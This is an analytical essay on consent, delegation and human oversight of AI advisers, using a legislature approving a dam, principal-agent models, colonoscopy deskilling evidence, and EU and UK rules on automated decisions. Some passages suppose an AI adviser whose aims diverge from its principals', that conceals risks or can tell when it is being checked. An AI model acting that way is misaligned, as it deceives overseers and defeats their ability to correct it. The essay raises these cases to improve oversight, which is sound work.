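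Only some AI tools need their own consent form. Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, think doctors should ask for explicit consent when an AI system makes the decision instead of supporting the doctor's, or when the doctor can't verify what it reports. For example, AI can predict from a normal heart tracing that a patient will later develop an irregular heartbeat. Acting on the prediction means taking a blood thinner for life, which makes bleeding more likely, even though the doctor has never seen the irregular heartbeat. The law sometimes requires more. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) notes that since August 2026 the AI Act has required disclosure whenever a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and that Italy requires it whenever doctors use AI in a patient's care.

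### From a patient to a people

When a principal authorizes a decision, it makes that decision its own and binding. Authorization does for a legislature or a people roughly what consent does for a patient. Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that nobody can authorize a decision without being sufficiently informed about it.

Slater compares citizens to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can fairly complain, even if she would have ordered the same furniture herself. He then imagines Landru, an AI system that designs better laws than politicians do. Politicians get used to adopting its proposals, and eventually a referendum makes them law automatically. The laws are good and fit what citizens want, but the citizens no longer authorize them. Slater argues that if Landru were a black box, citizens couldn't authorize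 its laws even by voting on each one.

1. A people is autonomous only if it is responsible for the important decisions about how it lives.
2. People can't be responsible for a decision if they are completely ignorant of what it involves and of the reasons in its favour.
3. If an AI system is a black box, nobody can tell the public why it favours one policy over another.
4. So the public can't authorize what the system decides.

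Slater would still let AI draft laws if the public votes on them and the system explains its reasons. Not everyone has to be able to follow the explanation, as long as some people can and they explain it to the rest.

The premise about responsibility is plausible, but it rules out only complete ignorance. The woman with kidney disease doesn't know why the system chose her tablets, but she knows what they are, how other patients did on them and what might go wrong. Most people would say the choice was hers and she was responsible for it. Legislators can know which villages the reservoir would flood, what the dam is for and how good the evidence of the adviser's reliability is. If she can authorize her treatment without knowing the system's reasons, it seems that they can authorize the dam without knowing the adviser's, although her decision, unlike theirs, is only about her own body.

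### Signing for people who refused

Consent changes only what others may do to the person who gives it. A vote by 60% of the patients on a ward wouldn't entitle a surgeon to remove another patient's kidney. But if 60% of the people in a valley vote for a dam, the other 40% also have to live with it, and some of them will lose their homes. They didn't consent to this, so the decision's legitimacy must rest on something else.

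Governments do many things without individual consent, and hardly anyone objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions changes to traffic rules, which can affect health more than most medical treatments do. A majority may have the right to bind everyone because each person had an equal vote, or because it can justify its decision to the people who lost. But a majority that binds everyone must understand more than the three things that Millum and Bromwich think a patient must understand. The woman can take her tablets on a hunch because she will suffer most if she is wrong, but legislators who act on a hunch are taking risks with other people's lives and, if Lafont is right, owe those people reasons.

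Refusal also works differently for a legislature than for a patient. A patient may refuse a safe operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and if there is no time to correct it, doctors still may not force the operation on him. His refusal counts even though he understands too little to give valid consent. But a legislature that rejects the new dam out of ignorance leaves everyone downstream under the old one, including those who wanted it replaced. Its members therefore can't claim a patient's right to refuse without a good reason.

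### When nobody can really refuse

The farmer may be unable to refuse. If the law lets the state take her house whatever she does, her signature shows at most that she was told this would happen. It would be more honest to call the form a notice and give her a hearing and compensation than to treat her signature as consent.

The legislature can refuse, but the alternative may be terrible. Patients face a similar problem. A respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025) asked about people who didn't want AI in their care, "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that autonomy doesn't give patients an unrestricted right to decide which tools a clinician may think with, although they have stronger claims over their bodies and data.

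Having no decent alternative doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A sick person can surely consent to an unpleasant drug if nothing else will save her life. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors got consent to amputate the legs of people who would otherwise have died, and it would be absurd to say the doctors should have left them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the proposal that consent is involuntary only if the person making the offer has unfairly taken away the other options, as a robber does by demanding "your money or your life".

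By this test, the legislature can freely approve the new dam if the old one has simply worn out. If the ministry let the old dam decay so that the members would have to accept its plan, the ministry is more like the robber. The case is harder to judge if nobody planned anything, but the legislature closed its engineering department after twenty years of good advice and now has no other design to consider. The members made that choice themselves, so it would be odd to say someone coerced them. Their successors have stronger grounds for complaint because they never had the choice.

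### Who has to tell the people

In a hospital, the doctor who asks for consent has a duty to tell the patient what she knows. Research ethics committees, courts and other doctors can also say what she should have told him. The public has much less protection when it relies on advice it cannot check. The ministers who present the adviser's plan know little more about its risks than the voters do, so they can tell the public everything they know and still leave out what matters most. If the adviser works for the legislature, the public is in a sense asking itself for permission. No outsider has both the missing facts and a duty to supply them.

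It would help to extend the rule suggested for doctors and treat anyone who presents the adviser's plan as knowing whatever the adviser has found. A minister would then have to ask the adviser for every risk that might change a reasonable resident's mind and publish the answers in plain language, and couldn't escape blame by not asking. This would work well with an honest adviser that reports only what people ask for, but not with one that conceals risks.

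### Agreeing to a plan or to a rule

Instead of deciding only about the dam, the people could adopt a standing rule of following the adviser's recommendations, as Slater's imagined citizens did with Landru. Patients sometimes ask for something similar when they tell a doctor to do whatever she thinks best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of this kind of blanket consent and want patients to keep making specific decisions. They object less to waivers that a patient can take back. Since 2018, American rules have also allowed people who give blood for one study to permit its use in studies that nobody has planned yet.

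| What the people agree to | What they can know beforehand | What they can't know |
|---|---|---|
| This dam | Which homes will go and what the dam is for | Whether the adviser's reasoning is sound |
| Letting the adviser open the spillway gates in a flood | What opening the gates does, and how well the adviser has handled past floods | When it will open them |
| Whatever the adviser recommends | How its past recommendations turned out | What it will recommend |

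People can be better informed, in one respect, when they agree to a rule than when they agree to a plan. Those who have watched the adviser manage the gates for ten years have seen how well the rule works, but they have never seen this dam face a flood. Someone who cares mainly about reliability may therefore feel safer with the rule.

People who adopt a rule of accepting whatever their adviser recommends can't say what they are permitting. Millum and Bromwich give "I would like to do something to your body" as an example of a description that is accurate but very general, and "whatever the adviser recommends" is about as vague. On their account, people who agree to it probably haven't understood what they are consenting to. They do understand if the rule covers only a dam's spillway gates, because there are only a few things anyone can do with a gate.

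Slater thinks a people is autonomous only if it keeps making decisions, so a vote every fifty years on keeping Landru would not be enough, though he doesn't say exactly how often people must vote. Even frequent votes on a broad rule may reveal very little about what voters object to. Suppose the adviser makes 5,000 decisions between votes, and a voter strongly objects to 50 of them. If she thinks the other 4,950 were better than anything politicians would have done, she will probably vote to keep the rule, and her vote won't show that she objected to anything. She could express her objections if the rule covered less, or if she could overrule single decisions. Either way, the adviser would still decide a great deal, and people would have to know enough about its decisions to recognize the ones they wanted to stop.

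## Delegation: who really decides when the adviser knows more

A legislature can keep the right to overrule its adviser on everything and still hardly ever use it, because it seldom knows enough to do better. The same thing happens in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognized right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole's explanation is that people lower down know more. They had bosses and employees in mind, but their model also fits a legislature with an AI adviser.

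### Why a better adviser leaves less reason to learn

In the model, a principal chooses one project out of several, or none. At first nobody can tell the projects apart, and at least one is so bad that picking at random isn't worth the risk. For the dam, it would go like this:

1. The legislature tries to find out what each design is worth to it. It succeeds with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. Trying costs g(E), which rises more and more steeply as E increases.
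2. The adviser investigates too, and succeeds with probability e.
3. If the legislature succeeds, it picks its best design, which is worth B.
4. If only the adviser succeeds, it recommends the design it likes best. On average this is worth αB to the legislature. The number α is the congruence between them, and lies above 0 and no higher than 1. The legislature approves the design, because αB is better than nothing.
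5. If neither succeeds, the legislature builds nothing and gets nothing.

The legislature's expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

For example, α would be 0.8 if there were two serious designs, one worth B to the legislature and the other worth nothing, and an 80% chance that the adviser preferred the one worth B.

A legislature gets B if it learns what the designs are worth and eαB on average if it doesn't, so the gain from learning is B(1 − eα) before cost. Suppose B is 100 and learning costs 200E². The legislature should then raise E until the cost of a further increase, 400E, equals the gain, 100(1 − eα).

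| Adviser | Gain from learning, before cost | E the legislature chooses | How often the adviser's choice prevails | Legislature's payoff after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, α = 0.8 | 60 | 15% | 42.5% | 44.5 |
| e = 1, α = 0.8 | 20 | 5% | 95% | 80.5 |
| e = 1, α = 0.95 | 5 | 1.25% | 98.75% | 95.0 |

As the adviser improves, the legislature gets better dams but decides less. This happens without anyone taking power from the legislature or tricking it, because given these payoffs, a sensible legislature would choose to know almost nothing about the dams it approves.

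However, the payoffs measure only results. People who think self-government matters for its own sake would say that the legislature also gains by knowing what it is deciding. If that were worth another 40, the gain from learning in the last row would be 45 instead of 5, and the legislature would choose an E of about 11%. It would still leave most decisions to the adviser, so even people who value understanding highly may end up with little of it.

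Busy principals learn even less. If the legislature had to split the same capacity for learning among ten plans like the one in the second row, E would fall from 5% to 0.5% for each. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention thesis examiners who get involved only once the thesis is finished, and then usually have to accept it. They also point out that someone whose favourite project doesn't suit the principal might submit it late, to leave less time for checking. A legislature could protect itself by automatically postponing the vote on any plan that arrives in the final month.

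The adviser may also have little reason to help the legislature learn. In the basic model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed boss only if, on average, he would get more from the boss's favourite project than from trying to find a project himself and get it approved. An adviser that always succeeds (e = 1) can never gain from a better-informed boss. Developers might train an AI adviser to explain things whether or not it gains from explaining them, but then the legislature depends on that training having worked.

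### If the adviser is less faithful than it seems

Suppose the adviser always succeeds, and the legislature believes α is 0.8 when it is really 0.3. The legislature chooses an E of 5%, as in the second row of the table. Before costs, it expects 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 80 = 81, but it gets less than half as much, 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 30 = 33.5. It may never notice the shortfall, because 95% of the time nobody in the legislature knows what the best design would have been worth.

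Discovering the true α helps the legislature surprisingly little if nothing else changes. It would raise E to 17.5%, and its net payoff would rise from 33 to about 36. Learning is so difficult that the legislature would still approve most of what the adviser recommends. It would get about 59 by switching to human engineers who find a good design only 60% of the time but want nearly the same things as the legislature (α = 0.95). In this model an adviser's value depends on e multiplied by α, which is 0.57 for the engineers and only 0.3 for the brilliant adviser.

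Aghion and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that the principal knows α. That assumption is fairly reasonable for a manager who has worked with someone for years. It is much less reasonable for a person advised by an AI whose record covers only questions that people could check, and which may be able to tell when they are checking.

Aghion and Tirole also assume in the basic model that α is positive. If it were −0.5, approving the adviser's favourite design would be worse than building nothing. A legislature that learned the truth only 5% of the time, and otherwise approved that design, would average 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 50 = −42.5. They recognize that α might be very negative in some circumstances, and give this as one reason a principal might keep formal authority.

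Another assumption is that anyone who investigates successfully knows the truth. The adviser then makes no mistakes for the legislature to catch, so the legislature's own knowledge is useful only when the two want different things. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) considers a different arrangement, in which an employee finds an idea and the manager then investigates it. The manager may find a fault that makes the idea bad for both of them, so the employee can benefit from her interference. The paper's example is Steve Jobs, whose designers at Apple often said his interventions motivated them, although he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box.

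Even a perfectly loyal adviser is worth checking if it is fallible and its mistakes cause large losses. Suppose the adviser on the dam always finds a design and wants exactly what the legislature wants, so that e and α are both 1. According to the formula, the legislature gains nothing by learning. But if 5% of the adviser's designs had a fault that would cause a loss of 1,000, a check that caught every fault would prevent an average loss of 50 per design, and one that caught a fifth of them would prevent 10.

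### What the right to overrule is worth

If the legislature gave the adviser formal authority as well, the adviser would build its favourite design and nobody could stop it. In the model, this makes a difference only when both know what the designs are worth and disagree about which to choose. The right to overrule is therefore worth Ee(1 − α)B, which is 1 in the second row of the table and about 0.06 in the third. Someone who favours handover could fairly ask why the legislature should insist on keeping a right worth so little.

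A legislature might gain little by giving an AI adviser formal authority. Aghion and Tirole give two main reasons for delegating such authority. Employees work harder at finding good projects if their boss can't reject the ones they choose, and people are more willing to take a job that lets them make decisions. Both reasons seem weak for an AI adviser, which presumably investigates just as hard either way and doesn't have to be persuaded to take the job. The company that owns the adviser may want more power, but the legislature can offer money instead.

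The 0.06 also depends on the legislature being right about α, and it covers only one decision. The calculation leaves out that a legislature that keeps formal authority can dismiss the adviser next year if this year's dam goes wrong.

### Two kinds of rubber stamp

A legislature can have real power over its adviser even if it has approved all of the adviser's last 200 plans and most people would call it a rubber stamp. The adviser may know that the legislature would refuse a bad plan, and so not submit one. But the legislature would have the same voting record if it were powerless, either because it couldn't recognize a bad plan or because it couldn't risk turning one down.

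Members who confuse the two may reject good plans to show their independence because they wrongly think they are powerless, or choose an adviser carelessly because they overestimate their power and expect to catch any problems later.

The threat of refusal works only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose the company that owns the adviser would make 10 million if it added an unnecessary wall to the plan and nobody noticed, but would lose 50 million if somebody did. Cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If the chance were 1%, the penalty would have to be 990 million to deter cheating. If it were zero, no penalty would be enough. A legislature can therefore be powerful without ever refusing anything, but only if it can recognize at least some bad plans.

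### When delegation turns into abdication

Political scientists have long argued about whether legislatures control the officials they delegate to. The sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracies keep their knowledge secret, and that a legislature that delegates to them has in effect abdicated. Others replied that legislators control budgets and appointments, so they can reward helpful officials and punish the rest. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, argue that both sides assumed what they needed to prove. Rewards and punishments are useless to legislators who don't know which officials deserve them. As long as a legislature can reward and punish officials, delegation amounts to abdication exactly when the legislature can't tell helpful actions from harmful ones.

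Legislators can inspect an agency's work themselves, but this takes a lot of time, and they delegated partly to save time. Otherwise they have to rely on reports from the officials or from outsiders with an interest in the matter, any of whom might lie. Lupia and McCubbins use a mathematical model to identify four things that can make such reports informative:

- a penalty for lying;
- some chance that another source will reveal the truth;
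- actions that cost the person taking them something;
- similar aims on the part of the person reporting and the legislature.

A legislature doesn't usually need all four, but if it has none of them, it can learn nothing from what people tell it.

How well the penalty deters lying depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered. If the penalty for a false report is 500 million and there is a 2% chance that the truth will come out, the expected penalty is 10 million. That would deter only lies that gain the company less than 10 million. The legislature would be protected against padding in the concrete bill, but not against a false claim that no other valley is suitable.

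Legislators can also infer less from the effort behind a proposal when their adviser is an AI. If an agency spends a year preparing a proposal, they can infer that it would change something important, since the agency wouldn't have bothered otherwise. An AI adviser might produce a hundred proposals in an afternoon, so the fact that it made one is very weak evidence that the proposal matters. The legislature could make proposals somewhat more informative by charging the company that provides the adviser for each one, but it would then hear fewer good ideas.

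It would help most if advisers and the people they advise had similar aims, but somebody has to establish that they do. Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, writes that in models of this kind a layperson can't assess whether an expert's statement is true, only whether the expert has an incentive to say it. People can investigate a company's incentives by looking at its contracts, but an AI system's aims, if it has any, are much harder to investigate.

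That leaves the chance that someone else will reveal the truth. Lupia and McCubbins suggest creating that chance by encouraging competition between informed parties who would enjoy damaging each other's reputations. Legislators can't judge a dispute between two AI systems about the whole plan, but a rival system may be able to point out an error that anyone could check. "Drill thirty metres east of the third borehole and you will hit sand" is much more useful to them than "The reasoning about rock stress is flawed." A legislature should therefore reward rivals for objections that people can test before the vote, and give little weight to the others.

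Landa also thinks people can test some arguments for themselves. A good argument may connect things the listener already believes in a way that is hard to think of but easy to recognize as right. For example, a critic might point out that the plan saves the cemetery but floods the only road to it, which anyone with a map can see. This works best when people hear both sides, since someone who hears only arguments for a plan may support it even if none of them was convincing. It doesn't work for the parts of the design that depend on a reasoning gap, because the members don't already hold the beliefs that the argument would connect.

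### Bosses who see only the results

A boss may be unable to judge a proposal but still see how it turns out. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy treat a subordinate's authority as a loan that the boss can take back at any time. The arrangement can last if both sides value the relationship. The boss approves proposals without understanding them, and the subordinate doesn't abuse that trust because the boss would stop approving them if the results were bad.

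This is good news for the grain forecasts. The ministry can't check a forecast in spring, but it sees the harvest every autumn, so an adviser that wants to keep the job has a strong reason to be honest. The ministry can have real power even if it approves every forecast and understands nothing about the method.

For the dam, the results come too late for a penalty to influence the company much. Suppose the company would pay 100 million if its dam failed, and discounts future costs at 10% a year. It would treat a penalty ten years away as equivalent to paying about 39 million today, and one a hundred years away as equivalent to paying about 7,000. Managers who expect to retire in ten years may not consider the later penalty at all.

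The legislature could see some results sooner by withholding payment unless the adviser correctly predicts how the finished dam will behave, such as how much water will seep through it in the first year. The company would then risk losing that payment soon after the dam is finished. But a dam could pass every such test and still have a spillway too small for the worst flood, so the legislature would remain almost powerless on that point.

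### Lending power and giving it away

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's loan differs from a gift because the boss can take it back. Some philosophers have thought that a people may lend its power to decide but can't give it away. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a people can entrust power to someone else but can't hand over its will. A people that simply promised to obey would stop being a people, because it would have a master. Rousseau did let the people appoint a government, but he thought of its members as holding a commission that the people could limit, change or take back. (He also thought that elected representatives couldn't make law on the people's behalf, so he would have objected to the legislature long before it consulted an AI system.)

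One of his reasons doesn't depend on his theory of what a people is. He thought a ruler's will might agree with the people's on some matter, but nobody could guarantee the agreement would last. In the model, α may be 0.95 today and 0.3 in twenty years. It could fall even if the adviser never changed, because people's priorities might change. Residents who wanted cheap electricity in 2026 might care more about their river in 2046. An adviser that was good at noticing such changes would reduce the danger, but people would need some way to respond if it stopped noticing them.

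John Stuart Mill made a related argument about individuals in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought the law should leave people alone in most decisions that affect only themselves, but should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. His reason was that we respect a person's choices because we value their freedom, and this choice would end it. Mill's argument is weaker against someone who values the results of their choices more than the freedom to make them. But there is a further objection to a whole people giving up its power forever, because that would also bind children who never agreed to it.

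Neither argument rules out irreversible decisions. The legislature may be right to build the reservoir even though the villagers can never have their old streets back once it fills. People who make an irreversible decision keep the right to make the next one, whereas permanently transferring authority takes away all their later decisions, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Many arrangements fall between keeping full control and giving it up permanently. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the principal lets the agent act without prior approval and can step in afterwards, but only at a large loss to itself. Their political example is a president, whom a legislature can remove only by impeachment. If stepping in loses the legislature 30 units, it will accept a decision that loses it 10 and reverse one that loses it 70. This is often a reasonable way to deal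 with an adviser, because the principal saves time on small matters and keeps control of large ones.

However, the cost of stepping in could rise from 30 to 100, and then to 200, as experienced engineers retire and nobody replaces them. The legislature would then put up with a decision that lost it 70, and later with one that lost it 150. A delegation can become permanent in this way without a vote or a change in the law.

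### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

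Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021, on some days but not others. In their main analysis, they compared only unassisted examinations, from roughly three months before and three months after the change. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

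| | Before the AI arrived | After, with the AI off | After, with the AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The rate at which unassisted doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points after the AI arrived (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The last column shows that doctors using the AI did no better than they had without it a few months earlier, which is awkward for its supporters. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing doctors who used it with unassisted doctors whose performance it had already worsened.

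The study wasn't a randomized comparison of doctors who had and hadn't used AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of this increase to Poland's suspension of its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers found per examination didn't change significantly.

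Later evidence is mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the research as inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, calls that study's results reassuring. Budzyń and colleagues said in their reply to critics that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question. A legislature would be rash to assume either that every profession will lose a fifth of its ability in three months or that its own engineers will stay as good as they are without any effort.

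Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. The difference matters when people want to revoke a delegation. Doctors who have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something might recover within weeks of its removal. Engineers who had forgotten how to design a spillway, or had never learned, would take years to replace.

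### Keeping enough skill to take decisions back

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that leaving a task to a reliable tool isn't harmful in itself and lets doctors give more attention to other tasks. It becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills that people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and measuring doctors' performance separately with and without it.

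This is sensible advice, but the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their examinations without AI, and their results still got worse. If the AI caused the decline, ordinary work without AI didn't prevent it. The doctors may have needed practice that tested them and told them what they had missed. Measuring people's unassisted performance is at least as important as giving them practice, because otherwise nobody would know whether the practice was working.

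The legislature could do something similar by having its own engineers design a small dam or bridge each year without the adviser, and asking outside engineers to grade the result. Its engineers don't need to match the adviser. In the earlier example, the legislature got 33 from the adviser with an α of 0.3, and 59 from human engineers who succeeded 60% of the time. With neither engineers nor an adviser, it would get only 12.5 on the same assumptions, so a legislature without engineers would keep an adviser it knew to be unfaithful, and the company would know this. Having engineers would make its threat to dismiss the adviser believable, and it might never have to carry the threat out.

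Keeping such a department is expensive, and it would look wasteful in every year that the adviser did well, because members would be paying engineers for worse designs than the ones they already had. They could limit the cost by keeping human skill only where a bad decision would be hard to survive, such as dams and water supply, and letting it go for things like bus shelters.

Even a good department might not be enough if the adviser has been in charge for long. Suppose it has built thirty dams whose gates open on a schedule that nobody else understands. The legislature can dismiss the adviser and have its own engineers design the thirty-first dam, but they won't know how to run the other thirty.

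## What separates oversight from sign-off

Suppose the legislature forbids anyone to build from one of the adviser's plans until an inspector has signed it. Her signature would look the same whether it reflected oversight or mere sign-off. Oversight is supervision by someone able to notice that a decision is wrong and change it, while sign-off is approval by someone who could not have reached a different judgment.

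Her refusal rate may not be much evidence of oversight either. Suppose she reviews 1,000 plans and 20 have a serious fault. If she refuses 2% of plans at random, she will seem fairly independent, but she will probably stop none of the faulty ones. If she refuses 2% of the sound plans and 60% of the faulty ones, she will stop about 12. She is an overseer only if she refuses faulty plans much more often than sound ones.

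### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that people oversee AI systems mainly to reduce risk, and ask what someone would need to succeed at it. They propose four conditions:

1. causal power: the overseer can change what the system does, or what results from it;
2. epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it;
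3. self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out;
4. fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

An overseer lacks causal power if she has only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Someone who can halt a factory robot only by halting the whole production line still has causal power, because an unattractive option is still a real one. Self-control is easy to lose, since watching a fleet of self-driving cars might be so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Someone with bad intentions can meet the other three conditions and still do more harm than good, like a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrules it when it ranks people of colour highly.

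The knowledge condition is fairly modest. Sterz and colleagues require only that the overseer know enough to achieve her aims. A person who sees a robot arm swinging towards a worker needs to know where the stop button is, but doesn't need to know anything about the robot's software. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

On one account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An inspector who lacks one of these isn't responsible for a dam, even if she signed its plan. People in that position seem to feel much the same. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

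Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. This is convenient for whoever built the system, who can always blame the overseer. But an overseer who signs a plan she knows she can't judge is still responsible for reassuring everyone who relies on her signature.

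### Meaningful human control

People debating autonomous weapons have often demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it means. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people it is supposed to serve, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for its effects.

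The dam plan meets the tracking condition if it would have been different had the residents cared more about the cemetery or had the rock been weaker. It meets the tracing condition if someone at the company or in the legislature knew the adviser's abilities and limits and accepted responsibility for using it. Neither condition requires anyone to follow the reasoning behind the design, which makes this account attractive when there is a reasoning gap.

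A system can track people's reasons while nobody is watching it, so a faithful adviser would pass the tracking test without an inspector. The legislature also needs some way to find out whether the plan tracks the residents' reasons. Asking the adviser about altered versions of the case would help, but only if it answers honestly. People know the adviser's abilities mostly from questions they could check, so it is doubtful that anyone understands what it can do on questions they can't check, as tracing requires.

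### Gates and switches

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different jobs, from labelling training examples to holding a theoretical power to override a system's hiring recommendations. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting these jobs by what would happen if the person did nothing. If there would be no decision, the person's role is "constitutive", which they compare to a gate. If the system would go ahead anyway but the person could stop or change the result, the role is "corrective", which they compare to a switch.

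A small change in the rules can turn oversight into sign-off. Suppose the adviser may open the spillway gates only if an operator approves. If the operator falls asleep, the gates stay shut. Under a rule that lets the adviser open them unless the operator objects within ten minutes, the gates open even if he is asleep.

A compulsory signature can stop a project, however little thought the signer gives it. If the inspector is on holiday, the dam doesn't get built, so her signature is part of the decision. But a lock that needed her thumbprint would be too. Baum and Laux therefore require more of a human overseer, who must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risk.

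They also argue that oversight is by nature corrective, so someone whose approval is required can oversee the system only by taking on a second role. This seems partly a matter of definition, since an inspector who must sign off on plans and checks them carefully does oversee them in the ordinary sense. But the argument does point to a conflict of interest, because plans need the legislature's approval and the legislature is also supposed to supervise the adviser. Members who have promised voters a new dam by the next election may not look very hard for reasons to stop it.

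For irreversible decisions, requiring approval before a plan starts (a gate) has a clear advantage over relying on people to stop it (a switch). If everyone overlooks a plan to flood a valley, the valley will be flooded unless the plan needed approval first.

### Where European and British law draw the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". A company might hope to avoid this restriction by paying someone to approve the decisions without reviewing them.

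The Court of Justice of the European Union made such evasion harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and sends the scores to banks. Formally, the bank decides whether to lend, but the Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports. Counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, so the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when others draw strongly on it.

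In effect, the judges asked whether the bank had real authority as well as formal authority. Their test concerns how much the score influences the bank and sets no standard for what the bank's staff must understand. A clerk who knew exactly how SCHUFA calculated its scores, and refused everyone with a low one, would draw on them just as strongly as a clerk who did the same without knowing how they were calculated. By the same reasoning, a legislature that has adopted every recommendation for twenty years has left the decisions to its adviser.

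Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The Data Protection Act's law enforcement provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) now use the same wording.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, has long held that rubber-stamping a decision isn't enough. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In its March 2026 draft guidance, the ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and does not accept ad hoc spot checks as sufficient, according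 to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
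- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets it to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation cites delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply. For older systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

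| Rule | What makes the human part count | What the reviewer has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after the SCHUFA ruling | The decision doesn't draw strongly on an automated result | No stated standard |
| UK law since February 2026 | The reviewer has the authority, discretion and competence to alter the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks (draft guidance) |
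| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | The overseer can monitor, override and stop the system | Its capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output |

None of these rules clearly requires a reviewer to follow the reasoning behind a particular answer, although a strict reading of "logic" might come close. The AI Act does require people to check individual answers in one case. Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a face recognition system, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately. That works because people can compare two faces without knowing how the system found the match. Two people could check the dam plan separately and both be unable to judge it.

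Baum and Laux think Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22, because the wording of Article 22 suggests that a person only has to be present. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the SCHUFA ruling and the new British definition have already moved the law beyond that reading.

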